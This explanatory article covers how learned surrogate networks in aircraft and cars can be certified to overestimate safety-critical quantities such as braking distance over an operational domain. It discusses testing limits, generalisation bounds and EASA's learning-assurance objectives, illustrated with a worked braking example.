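# Certifying Learned Components in Aircraft and Cars: Guaranteed Bounds over an Operational Domain

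## What is a learned surrogate, and what does it mean to over-approximate?

A learned surrogate is a trained model, usually a neural network, that replaces a slower or larger computation, called its reference function. The reference function may be a physics simulation, a formula or a table of precomputed values. Aircraft and car makers are interested in surrogates because on-board computers are far weaker than the ones engineers use for design. A surrogate only approximates its reference function, though, and when safety depends on the result, an error in one direction can be dangerous. If a surrogate understates the distance an aircraft needs to stop, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, while overstating it may lead the crew to give up a landing they could have made. Some engineers therefore look for a guarantee that the error stays on the safe side under all the conditions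 in which the vehicle may operate.

Engineers also use the word surrogate more broadly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), defines a surrogate model as a mathematical model that approximates the behaviour of a complex system, such as an engine or an airframe. A learned surrogate in the narrower sense is a network that approximates a simulation, which itself approximates the aircraft. A proof about the network compares it only with the simulation, so the proof does not reveal any mistakes in the simulation.

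### Why engineers replace the reference

Reference models tend to be heavy. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a set of slides from Airbus, lists memory, computing power and computing time as the obstacles to putting them on board. Many began as design tools, and Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, point out that such models usually run too slowly for use in real time. Engineers have built networks to get round this in quite different jobs:

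- A braking-distance network estimates how far an aircraft will roll before it stops, in place of a physics model.
- A collision-avoidance network replaces a very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres.
- A cruise-altitude network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace suggests an efficient flight level to the pilot, in place of what Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call a computationally intensive algorithm.

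The collision-avoidance table for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, holds 600 million scores, one for each of five pieces of advice (carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly) at each of 120 million combinations of distance, angle, speed and other variables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The paper estimates that anything under 120 MB would suit the older computers already in service, and its network needed 2.4 MB.

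A table can also be shrunk without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still treats the table's size as a serious obstacle on drones, and proposes a compressed data structure that returns exactly the original values. A network is not guaranteed to do that, which is why its errors need to be bounded.

### A braking example

A car travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a. It stops after a distance of

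f(v) = v²/(2a).

With a = 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, this becomes f(v) = v²/10. The speed v ranges from 0 to 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, 40 m from 20 m/s and 90 m from 30 m/s. The formula leaves out the driver's reaction time, the slope of the road and the state of the tyres, and it is simple enough to compute without a network. As in the aircraft case, the distance grows with speed, and underestimating it is the dangerous error.

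Here is a surrogate for it, with weights set by hand instead of by training:

g(v) = v + 2·max(0, v − 10) + 2·max(0, v − 20).

This is a very small neural network. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, a standard building block of networks, and the first term v is the same thing as max(0, v) because speeds here are never negative. The graph of g consists of straight lines joining the true stopping distances at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s. Between two neighbouring joints p and q the error works out as

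g(v) − f(v) = (v − p)(q − v)/10,

which is zero at the joints, positive between them and at most 2.5 m, halfway along. At 15 m/s, for instance, the network gives 25 m and the car needs 22.5 m. So g never falls below f anywhere from 0 to 30 m/s, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Real surrogates have thousands of weights and a reference with no simple formula, which is why they need special methods of training, such as majoring points, or of checking.

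### Two things called over-approximation

People in this field use "over-approximate" for two different requirements, and Ducoffe uses it for both in the same slides. One requirement concerns the output. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, write it as

g(x) ≥ f(x) for all x in D,

where D is a set of inputs, the domain, and they want a theorem behind it. A clearer word for this is overestimate. On its own the inequality is easy to satisfy. A surrogate that answers 90 m at every speed overestimates f on the whole domain and is useless, since it would demand 90 m of clear road from a car at walking pace. Gauffriau and her or his co-workers would reject it too, because they also ask that g stay close to f.

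In the paper's test case, the output of an aircraft function decides whether the aircraft launches a certain action. With the overestimating network, the aircraft launches the action only when it is safe, but as a result it does so less often.

The other requirement is that the input set D, which the engineers analysed, must contain every condition the vehicle can meet in operation. D may also contain conditions that never occur, which do no harm to safety but can make the proof harder. Ducoffe states on one slide that certification authorities require applicants to over-approximate the operational domain in this way. The slide cites no regulation, so it is better evidence of how an industrial researcher understands the authorities than of what they have written.

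The braking guarantee fails if either requirement does. Suppose a car reaches 35 m/s. It needs 122.5 m to stop, but the network gives 115 m, which is 7.5 m short. The theorem is still true, but it covers only speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, so it doesn't apply to this car. Extending D to 40 m/s does not help by itself, because the inequality is false above 30 m/s and any correct check would reject the network. An engineer would have to change the network too, and adding the term 2·max(0, v − 30) is enough to restore the overestimate up to 40 m/s.

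Suppose every car stays below 30 m/s, but someone lowers the network's output by 1 m, perhaps to reduce its average error. D contains every speed that occurs, but at 20 m/s the network gives 39 m when the car needs 40 m.

Let O be the set of conditions met in operation. To conclude that g ≥ f on O, the argument needs both g ≥ f on D and O ⊆ D. The inequality can be proved mathematically, but showing that O ⊆ D, for example that cars of this type never exceed 30 m/s, requires evidence about cars, drivers and speed limiters.

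For some quantities, it is safer to underestimate. A driver who believes the remaining range is 430 km when it is 400 km may end up stranded, and the same error is more dangerous in an aircraft. Gauffriau and colleagues list remaining range and the maximum load a structure can carry, alongside braking distance, as uses for guaranteed overestimation, but a safe surrogate has to underestimate the first two. The same mathematics applies with a change of sign, since g ≤ f is equivalent to −g ≥ −f, and an overestimate and an underestimate together give an interval that must contain the true value of f. For an underestimate, the input set D must still contain every operating condition.

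Neither overestimating nor underestimating collision-avoidance scores is always safe. The system picks the manoeuvre with the best score, so its choice depends on the order of the five scores. Julian and colleagues trained their network to overestimate the score of the best manoeuvre and underestimate the other four, which encourages the right choice but does not guarantee it.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

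To compare D with the operating conditions, engineers need a written description of those conditions, and EASA asks for two. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole product, including its operating limits, the weather and the geography. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the machine learning constituent (one or more trained models and their data processing). The ODD can include parameters that make sense only at that level, such as camera image brightness or blur from vibration.

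EASA allows the ranges in the ODD to be narrower than those in the OD if the model performs well enough only in part of the OD. In exceptional cases, they can also be wider, to improve the model's performance. If the braking car may drive at up to 30 m/s and the network's ODD stops at 25 m/s, something other than the network has to supply the distance when the car is driving faster than 25 m/s. EASA therefore expects applicants to write requirements for monitoring the ODD in operation.

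Ranges can also depend on one another. A car might have permission to drive at 30 m/s on a dry road and only 20 m/s on a wet one. The simplest set D that contains all of this is a rectangle, every speed up to 30 m/s combined with every road condition, and it includes fast driving in the wet, which the OD rules out. That is an over-approximated domain with something to spare. (The formula f(v) = v²/10 could not serve there, since a wet road changes a.)

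In the car industry, the ODD describes the conditions for the entire driving system, which is roughly what EASA means by the OD, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025). A claim that a network is safe "over its ODD" can therefore refer to different sets of conditions for cars and aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also contrasts how the ODD is built: developers of self-driving cars use scenarios, while the paper's own approach for aircraft starts from data.

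### Assurance levels and who gives approval

How much evidence a developer must produce depends on what happens if the function fails. The aircraft and car industries both express this as an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be but is not a permitted failure rate.

In aviation, the development assurance level (DAL) runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where failure has no effect on safety. For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run in the opposite order, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers determine the ASIL from how badly a failure could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could still control the car. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the cruise-altitude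 network is a DAL D function because it only gives advice and a pilot always decides.

The industries also differ in who judges the evidence and when. An aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The manufacturer shows that the design meets the rules, and an authority, EASA in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, examines the evidence.

Cars need type approval in the European Union and in other countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations. Before sale, a national authority checks a representative vehicle or component against the regulations, often with the help of a testing organisation. The approval then covers every unit the manufacturer builds to the same type. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it.

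In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The agency might therefore not see a proof that a braking surrogate never underestimates until it had begun an investigation, whereas an aviation authority would see such a proof before the first passenger flight.

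## Why is a small average error not enough for a safety function?

### From a hazard to a one-sided requirement

Aircraft makers decide how reliable a function has to be by working out what happens when it fails. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the aircraft's functions, identify how each could fail, and grade every failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the people on board. The assurance levels A to E are based on these grades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on its system safety rule, defines the grades for large aeroplanes.

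If the aircraft braking-distance network overestimates the distance during an approach, the crew may divert to another airport needlessly. The FAA lists extra workload "such as routine flight plan changes" as an example of a minor failure, and a needless diversion is usually little worse than that unless the aircraft is low on fuel. An underestimate may lead to a runway overrun, which can kill people if it happens at speed, and the failure would then be hazardous or catastrophic.

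The resulting requirement is only that the network must not underestimate. Gauffriau and colleagues write that underestimating can cause a potentially deadly hazard that authorities will not accept. They cite no rule, but the grading above leads to the same conclusion when nothing else protects the aircraft. If something else does, the requirement can be looser. For example, if crews always keep 50 m of runway in reserve beyond the displayed figure, a network that never underestimates by more than 50 m is still safe. The engineers then need a limit on the network's worst underestimate.

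The limit has to hold wherever the crew may use the function, because the approval covers rare conditions as well as common ones. The FAA expects equipment to work properly throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual. In risk calculations, applicants should usually treat any condition the aeroplane is designed for as certain to occur, and one of the FAA's examples is the landing distance given in the manual. An applicant therefore cannot easily excuse errors on short runways by showing that few flights use them. The FAA does accept lower probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have the data. But they cannot spread a landing risk over the whole flight, so a function that matters only during landing has to meet its target during landing, however long the flight is.

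### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The braking car from the previous section needs f(v) = v²/10 metres to stop, and its small network g overestimates this distance by 0 to 2.5 m. The average excess over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s is 1.67 m. To make the network more accurate, an engineer could subtract 1.67 m from every output so that the errors average zero. The root mean square error, a common measure of accuracy, then falls from 1.83 m to 0.75 m. But the new network underestimates the stopping distance at 42% of speeds. At 20 m/s, for example, it gives 38.3 m, but the car needs 40 m.

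A larger network makes smaller errors but underestimates just as often. With joints every 1 m/s instead of every 10 m/s, all the errors shrink by a factor of 100 and the root mean square error is less than a centimetre. The network still underestimates at 42% of speeds, because the error curve between two joints keeps its shape. If the errors were symmetric about zero, the network would underestimate at half of all speeds, however small the errors were.

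Ordinary training tends to produce this result. It minimises the mean squared error, and a network's output normally includes a constant that training can adjust. The mean squared error is lowest when that constant makes the errors on the training data average zero, so some of them must be negative unless the fit is perfect. Ducoffe reports that an aircraft braking-distance network that Airbus researchers trained this way was accurate but underestimated the distance in 55% of tests. A second network, trained with an asymmetric version of the squared error, underestimated it in 53%.

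An underestimate of a centimetre is harmless, but a small average error does not guarantee that every underestimate is small. Suppose a network is exact at every speed except in a band 0.3 m/s wide, where its estimate is 10 m too low. The band makes up 1% of the speed range, so the mean absolute error is only 0.1 m. By Markov's inequality, a mean error of 0.1 m rules out errors of 10 m at more than 1% of inputs, but it does not establish whether any such errors exist or where they lie.

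### What failure-free tests can show

Instead of averaging errors, engineers can count underestimates. Let p be the probability that the network underestimates on a randomly chosen input. The probability of n independent tests without a single underestimate is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p were high, a long run of tests without a failure would be unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 75,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is still about 4 in 100,000.

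The table compares this rule with the FAA's targets, which are averages per flight hour that the FAA describes as orders of magnitude. The last column assumes real-time testing on a single system.

| Grade of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
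| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It therefore aimed for systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Later it assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, so each had to occur less than once in a billion hours.

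In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot practically confirm such low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Repairing faults as they are found does not shorten the testing enough. Extrapolating from the fault records of six real programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last repair needed to reach the target would alone take tens or hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

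Those figures are for control software that receives about ten inputs a second, and a surrogate can be much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system would need only 1.3 years of testing if it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. A braking-distance network that runs once per landing is close to that case, and the reference function gives the right answer for every test. If the reference takes one second to run, three billion comparisons would take one processor 95 years or a thousand processors about five weeks, which is a lot of computing but possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

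A harder problem is that the 3/n rule holds only if the test inputs arise in the same proportions as in operation. Suppose a network underestimates only at one unusual kind of airport, which accounts for one landing in a million. A run of 75,000 realistic tests would miss the problem 93% of the time. If an airline then opens a route to such an airport and makes one landing in a hundred there, the same network will fail 10,000 times as often for that airline. Newer statistical methods have the same weakness. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, point out that methods of this family assume the calibration data and the data met in use have the same distribution. For a target of one in a billion, engineers would also have to know how often one-in-a-billion conditions occur, and few operators have records of billions of landings.

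Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by drawing test inputs uniformly from the domain D, but then the result depends on how large they make D. In the car example, the band where the network fell 10 m short made up 1% of speeds up to 30 m/s. If the engineers extend D to 60 m/s, and the network is safe at the added speeds, the failure probability drops to 0.5% even though the car is no safer. Making D too large doesn't weaken a guarantee that covers every point, but it can make the failure probability misleadingly low.

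### Where the one-in-a-billion target applies

The FAA's numerical targets cover only causes of failure that engineers can treat statistically, such as the failure of an electronic part, so the FAA does not ask developers to test software for 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* quotes the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft with the words "excluding software faults". For mistakes in requirements, design and programming, the FAA relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, because it says exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical.

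A network's underestimate is a design mistake. Butler and Finelli observe that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and only the arrival of the inputs that trigger them is random. If a network underestimates for a heavy aircraft on a wet runway at a certain speed, it will do so every time an aircraft of that type meets those conditions. The FAA adds that even a calculated rate below one in a billion is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur. An applicant who has found such an underestimate inside the approved domain will have trouble arguing that it is improbable.

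### Why generalisation bounds do not close the gap

Learning theory has its own way of predicting performance on new data, the generalisation bound. To apply one here, count an underestimate as 1 and any other output as 0, so that the average is the rate of underestimation. One of the simplest bounds is

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

R̂ is the rate of underestimation on the n training examples, and R is the rate on new data from the same source. N is the number of networks that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the training data were so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The bound includes ln N because training selects the network after seeing the data, and one of many candidates may fit that data by luck.

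For a network of realistic size, the term is huge. Ducoffe puts surrogates at around 50,000 parameters. If each is 32 bits, ln N is about 1.1 million. With the Airbus researchers' 544,000 training examples, the square root comes to 1.01. The bound then limits the rate of underestimation to 101%, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 100%. Theorists have tighter bounds, but Gauffriau and colleagues judged in 2021 that these too were very pessimistic compared with what networks achieve in practice.

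A fresh test set gives a tighter limit because the engineers have fixed the network before they look at the test data, so ln N drops out and the 3/n rule applies. With 181,000 tests and no failures, the limit would be about 1.7 in 100,000. Even a perfectly tight generalisation bound would only limit an average over data from the same source, and Gauffriau and colleagues stress that an average does not exclude failures. EASA nevertheless has an objective on generalisation.

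### The case for accepting a stated failure rate

Some researchers prefer certifying a failure rate to seeking a guarantee at every point. They have a good practical argument, since sampling treats the network as a black box and works on networks far too large for current proof methods. For example, the sample size in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* depends on neither the number of inputs nor the learning algorithm. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) presents another sampling method, which handles large networks that label every pixel of an image.

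For braking distance, *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines a surrogate as safe if it overestimates the reference with high probability. The researchers take a trained network, find its largest underestimate on a separate calibration set, and raise all its outputs by that amount. They then prove a bound that holds for every possible shift at once, because they cannot apply the 3/n rule directly to the same data they used to choose the shift.

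Using 181,000 calibration cases, Ducoffe reports that the raised network underestimates with a probability of at most 4 in 10,000. The chance of drawing calibration data for which this bound fails is one in a billion, which is a measure of confidence in the bound and not the network's failure rate. In separate tests, the estimated rate of underestimation was at most 1 in 100,000. Raising the estimates made the network less accurate. Its mean squared error rose from between 5 and 6 to at least 94, even when the network was trained with the shift in mind. A guaranteed rate of 4 in 10,000 landings is still far above the FAA's target for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft would need some other protection as well.

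Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority first state publicly what failure probability it accepts and over which inputs, much as a government accepts some accidents when it sets a speed limit. The developer then samples the system to show that its failure probability is below that limit. Making the value judgement explicit is an advantage, but the proposed numbers are hard to reach. Their worked example, a camera system for emergency braking, has a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they give no measured results for it. They suggest calculating the number of samples from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. Under that inequality, estimating an average to within one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or 73,000 years at a million images a second.

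Their method also estimates the failure probability around each image by fitting a normal distribution to the network's scores, and they acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normally distributed. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact results. That accuracy is impressive for a common failure, but it is little help in determining whether a rare one happens once in a billion times.

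Sampling works better for less demanding targets. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a network that finds the runway in camera images for the autonomous-flight company Xwing. Their illustrative hazard assessment classes a missed runway as a major failure and permits it in 1 in 10,000 approaches, which is ten times looser than the FAA's limit for major failures. They kept back 3,488 real images from nine flights for certification. Even if the images were independent and the network had passed on all of them, the 3/n rule would have given an upper limit of about 9 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

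Durand and colleagues therefore turn to a simulator. An algorithm chooses test conditions near the suspected boundary between success and failure, fits a model of where failures occur, and weights those failures by how common their conditions are. They deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, when the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, well above the target. They suggest improving the network or switching it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it works better. This estimate depends on the simulator, the fitted model and the assumed mix of approaches. They also note that EASA regards an estimate of the failure probability as necessary but insufficient.

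### What redundancy can add

An aircraft could carry three networks and let them vote, in case one is wrong. Butler and Finelli calculate how often such a vote would fail for ordinary programs. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two programs fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as about one in a hundred hours.

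It is a poor assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Three networks trained on samples from the same reference function have even more in common, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

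A check that works in a different way is more convincing. In the runway system of Durand and colleagues, conventional software tests whether the detected corners form a plausible runway and compares the resulting position with satellite navigation and the airport's landing beam. These checks can catch an error that three similar networks would all make, but they help only if they detect it in time and the crew or the autopilot has a safe alternative. A braking-distance estimate that is 8% too low may look plausible, and the obvious way to detect the error is to run the reference function, which needs too much memory or computation to run on board.

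### When a bound at every point is worth its cost

A failure rate is enough when the consequences are limited and the developer can show that the tests resemble operation. It is also the realistic choice for camera images, where nobody can write down a reference function that gives the right answer for every scene. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lists the failure-free uses or hours needed for different levels of reliability. According to the standard, showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

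If an independent system can catch the network's errors, the network may need only a moderately low failure rate. A known worst error may also be acceptable if the aircraft already has enough margin for it. But engineers cannot determine the worst error from a sample of tests unless they know how the functions behave between the test points.

A bound at every point makes most sense for a severe hazard with no independent check, especially if operators may later fly to other airports or in other weather. The proof doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs, so it still holds if routes change, as long as the new conditions stay inside D. This approach requires longer analysis and restrictions on the network, and it leads to some needless overestimation. Engineers also need to know something about the reference between the points where they have computed it. Braking distance is a good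 candidate because it has few inputs and is known to increase with the aircraft's speed when everything else is equal.

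## What do aviation authorities ask of a learned component?

Applicants who want to put a learned surrogate on an aircraft today work from guidance more than from rules. In Europe, the main text is EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 of 2024. It lists numbered objectives and, for many of them, methods that EASA expects to accept as means of compliance. EASA warns that the paper is not definitive guidance, but the agency can apply the objectives to a particular project through a document called a certification review item. In the United States, the FAA works out the criteria with each applicant.

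Neither EASA's learning objectives nor the FAA's roadmap for AI explicitly requires a surrogate to overestimate its reference function, or an applicant to over-approximate the operational domain. An applicant who needs such a guarantee writes it into the component's safety requirements. The authority then expects evidence that the network meets those requirements, and most of the guidance is about that evidence.

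### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers who write conventional software break each requirement into smaller ones until each is small enough to program, so a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the reason for it. A reviewer can still do this with the hand-made braking network, which includes the term 2·max(0, v − 10) because the graph has to bend at 10 m/s. But in a trained network with 50,000 weights, nobody can give a reason for any single weight.

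EASA introduced learning assurance to make up for the missing trail. It is a planned set of activities to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and copes with new data and disturbances. EASA's general aim is for the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to design and back up through testing. EASA draws the development of a learned component as a W. In the first V of the W, the developer gathers data, trains the network and verifies the trained model. In the second, the developer turns that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verifies this version, which EASA calls the inference model. Conventional methods still cover the initial requirements and the final check of the finished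 component against them.

Developers can repeat parts of the W. If the trained model does poorly on the test data, they may add examples or change the training, but they may then need a new test set because the old one has influenced the network. Under Issue 02, EASA does not accept networks that continue to learn in operation.

### The requirement and the domain

The applicant first captures the requirements for the component (objective DA-02), including those from the aircraft's safety assessment. For a braking-distance network, one requirement might be that, for every input in the ODD, the output is at least the distance given by the reference function. Once the applicant has written this requirement down, every later objective about requirements applies to it.

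Next the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD (DA-03). Experts in the aircraft system and in the learned component check whether the parameters, their ranges and the links between them are correct and complete (DA-07). The applicant examines the ODD again once the data and the network exist (DM-08). EASA relies on expert review for this step and does not ask for a proof that the ODD contains every operating condition.

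EASA also wants the system to check whether its inputs are within the ODD while it runs (EXP-05), and wants the designers to provide functions that keep the operation safe when an input falls outside it. EASA considers this monitoring fairly simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for camera images.

For the braking car, a monitor loosens the requirement O ⊆ D. Each condition that cars meet in operation then only has to lie in D or set off the monitor in time for something else to supply the distance. But the monitor can only check what the car measures. If the network assumes a dry road and no sensor detects water, the car can leave the domain at 20 m/s without any alarm.

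The boundaries of the ODD also matter when operations change. EASA gives the example of a function approved for one airport that needs approval for another. If the boundaries shift, the applicant has to revisit the objectives on data, generalisation and verification, even if the function and network design stay the same. An applicant who includes a wide range of runway lengths and slopes from the start may avoid some of this work.

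### Complete and representative data

Under objective DM-07, the applicant checks that the data are complete, meaning they cover the ODD. One method EASA suggests is to split each parameter's range into intervals, which divides the input space into boxes, and then count the examples in each box.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs and intervals. Dividing each of a surrogate's six inputs into ten intervals gives a million boxes. Even a data set as large as the Airbus researchers' 544,000 training examples would leave at least 456,000 boxes empty. Five intervals for each input give only 15,625 boxes, with about 35 examples in each on average. But each interval then covers 6 m/s of a 30 m/s speed range, and a box with 35 examples could easily contain a narrow band of speeds that has no examples and where the network underestimates.

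EASA says applicants have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. It draws on MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, and does not set a standard number of boxes.

The data should also be representative, meaning that conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. Standard statistical tests can compare the two distributions, for example of altitude. This aim can conflict with covering rare conditions, since a data set that matches real operations will contain very few heavy aircraft on short, wet runways.

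Developers of surrogates have an advantage here because they can run the reference function at any extra points they like. For most safety-related components, EASA would ideally like real-world test data, but it allows a surrogate's test data to come entirely from the high-fidelity model.

### Generalisation

Under objective LM-04, the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA writes such a bound in the form

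P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ.

E_in is the network's error on the training data, and E_out is its expected error in operation. The gap between them should be smaller than ε, and δ limits the chance that the training data were too unusual for this to hold.

The applicant includes the gap in the safety assessment as a margin. Suppose the assessment allows an underestimate in 1 of 1,000 landings, and the bound on the gap is 0.4 in 1,000. The network may then underestimate in at most 0.6 in 1,000 training cases. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training to get a tighter bound, or changing the system around the network.

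EASA advises applicants to choose an error measure that fits the hazard. Mean squared error is a poor fit for braking distance, because it penalises a 2 m overestimate as much as a 2 m underestimate. The rate of underestimation fits the hazard better, although it counts a 1 cm shortfall the same as a 50 m one.

As an example of a bound, EASA gives

|E_out − E_in| < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

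Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the chosen family of networks can fit. If d is 50,000, about the number of parameters in the surrogates that Ducoffe describes, and n is 544,000, the gap is 53%. That is smaller than the 101% from the simpler bound in the previous section, but just as useless for safety. Shrinking the gap to 1 in 1,000 would require about 870 billion examples.

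EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It points to bounds from the testing phase as an alternative. These bounds do not depend on the network's complexity, but they need a large separate test set.

Engineers can calculate a complexity bound before training because it covers every network that training could produce, but they can calculate a bound from test data only once the network is finished. Issue 02 places LM-04 in the preparation for training and adds a second objective, LM-14, under which the applicant checks the promised bound against the test data after training.

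Both objectives concern averages. In EASA's own description, the bounds hold "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs".

### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" for two properties. A training procedure is stable if small changes, such as different starting weights or a few replaced examples, produce similar networks (LM-11). A trained model is stable if small disturbances of its input, such as sensor noise, do not significantly change its output (LM-12). EASA wants the applicant to verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD.

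A proof that a trained network never underestimates concerns a single set of weights, so it does not depend on how stable the training was. But if the developer retrains the network, an unstable training procedure may produce weights for which the proof fails.

Sensor noise can more directly cause an unsafe output despite a correct proof. Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s and its speed sensor reads 19.5 m/s. The network gives 38.5 m. A car at 19.5 m/s needs 38.0 m, so the inequality g ≥ f holds, but this car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 m. The theorem compares the two functions at the speed the network receives, which may differ from the car's actual speed.

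If the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 m/s, the engineers can add 0.5 m/s to every reading before it reaches the network. The network then never receives a speed below the true one, and because stopping distance grows with speed, its answer is safe again. The input could now reach 31 m/s, so the engineers must either widen the network's domain or cap the input at 30 m/s. Such changes are a good reason to settle the sensor tolerances before starting a proof.

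For the robustness objective (LM-13), the applicant tests unusual cases inside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, and "adversarial" inputs chosen to make the network fail. EASA calls formal methods, which use mathematical proof, a promising means of compliance for this objective, but in 2024 it considered them limited to local evaluations, which examine the neighbourhood of one input at a time. A proof that a surrogate never underestimates anywhere in its ODD covers far more than one such neighbourhood.

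### Checking the trained model and the deployed one

Objective LM-10, under which the applicant verifies the trained model against its requirements, fits a one-sided guarantee most closely. EASA recommends testing, with an analysis to confirm that the test cases cover every requirement. Tests can show that the mean error on a given data set is below 1 m, but tests alone cannot show that the model never underestimates over a continuous range of speeds. Because EASA recommends but does not require testing at this stage, an applicant can offer a proof.

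EASA also expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters (LM-16). Six parameters form 15 pairs. With ten intervals for each parameter, every pair has 100 combinations, so the tests have to cover 1,500 combinations instead of a million. That is practical, but a network that underestimates only for a heavy aircraft on a wet runway at a certain speed could pass, because the tests might include each pair of these conditions without including all three together.

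The developer then prepares the network for the aircraft's computer, which can change the network's answers. Engineers may remove weights that contribute little or store weights with fewer digits. EASA wants them to treat any such change that affects behaviour as part of the training stage, so that they verify the altered network (LM-06). After the conversion, the applicant checks that the network has kept its required properties (IMP-06). EASA expects this check to require specific verification methods, including formal methods.

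A tight surrogate is sensitive to such changes. The hand-made braking network equals f exactly at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, so if the car's computer rounds the output down at any of these speeds, the network underestimates f. If the engineers can show that rounding never lowers the output by more than 1 cm, they can restore the guarantee by adding 1 cm to every output.

Under IMP-11, the applicant verifies the deployed network against its requirements again, and EASA describes testing as necessary for this step. The applicant runs the tests on the target computer, and also with the rest of the subsystem connected, including the sensors. A proof about the weights would therefore not replace these tests, which can reveal mistakes the proof doesn't address, such as passing a speed in knots to a network that expects metres per second.

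### Extra objectives for surrogates

All of these objectives apply to surrogates. EASA describes a network that replaces a physics model as "another step away from reality", and it adds two objectives for surrogates. The applicant should establish how accurate and faithful the reference model is (SU-01), and should identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty from using a surrogate (SU-02).

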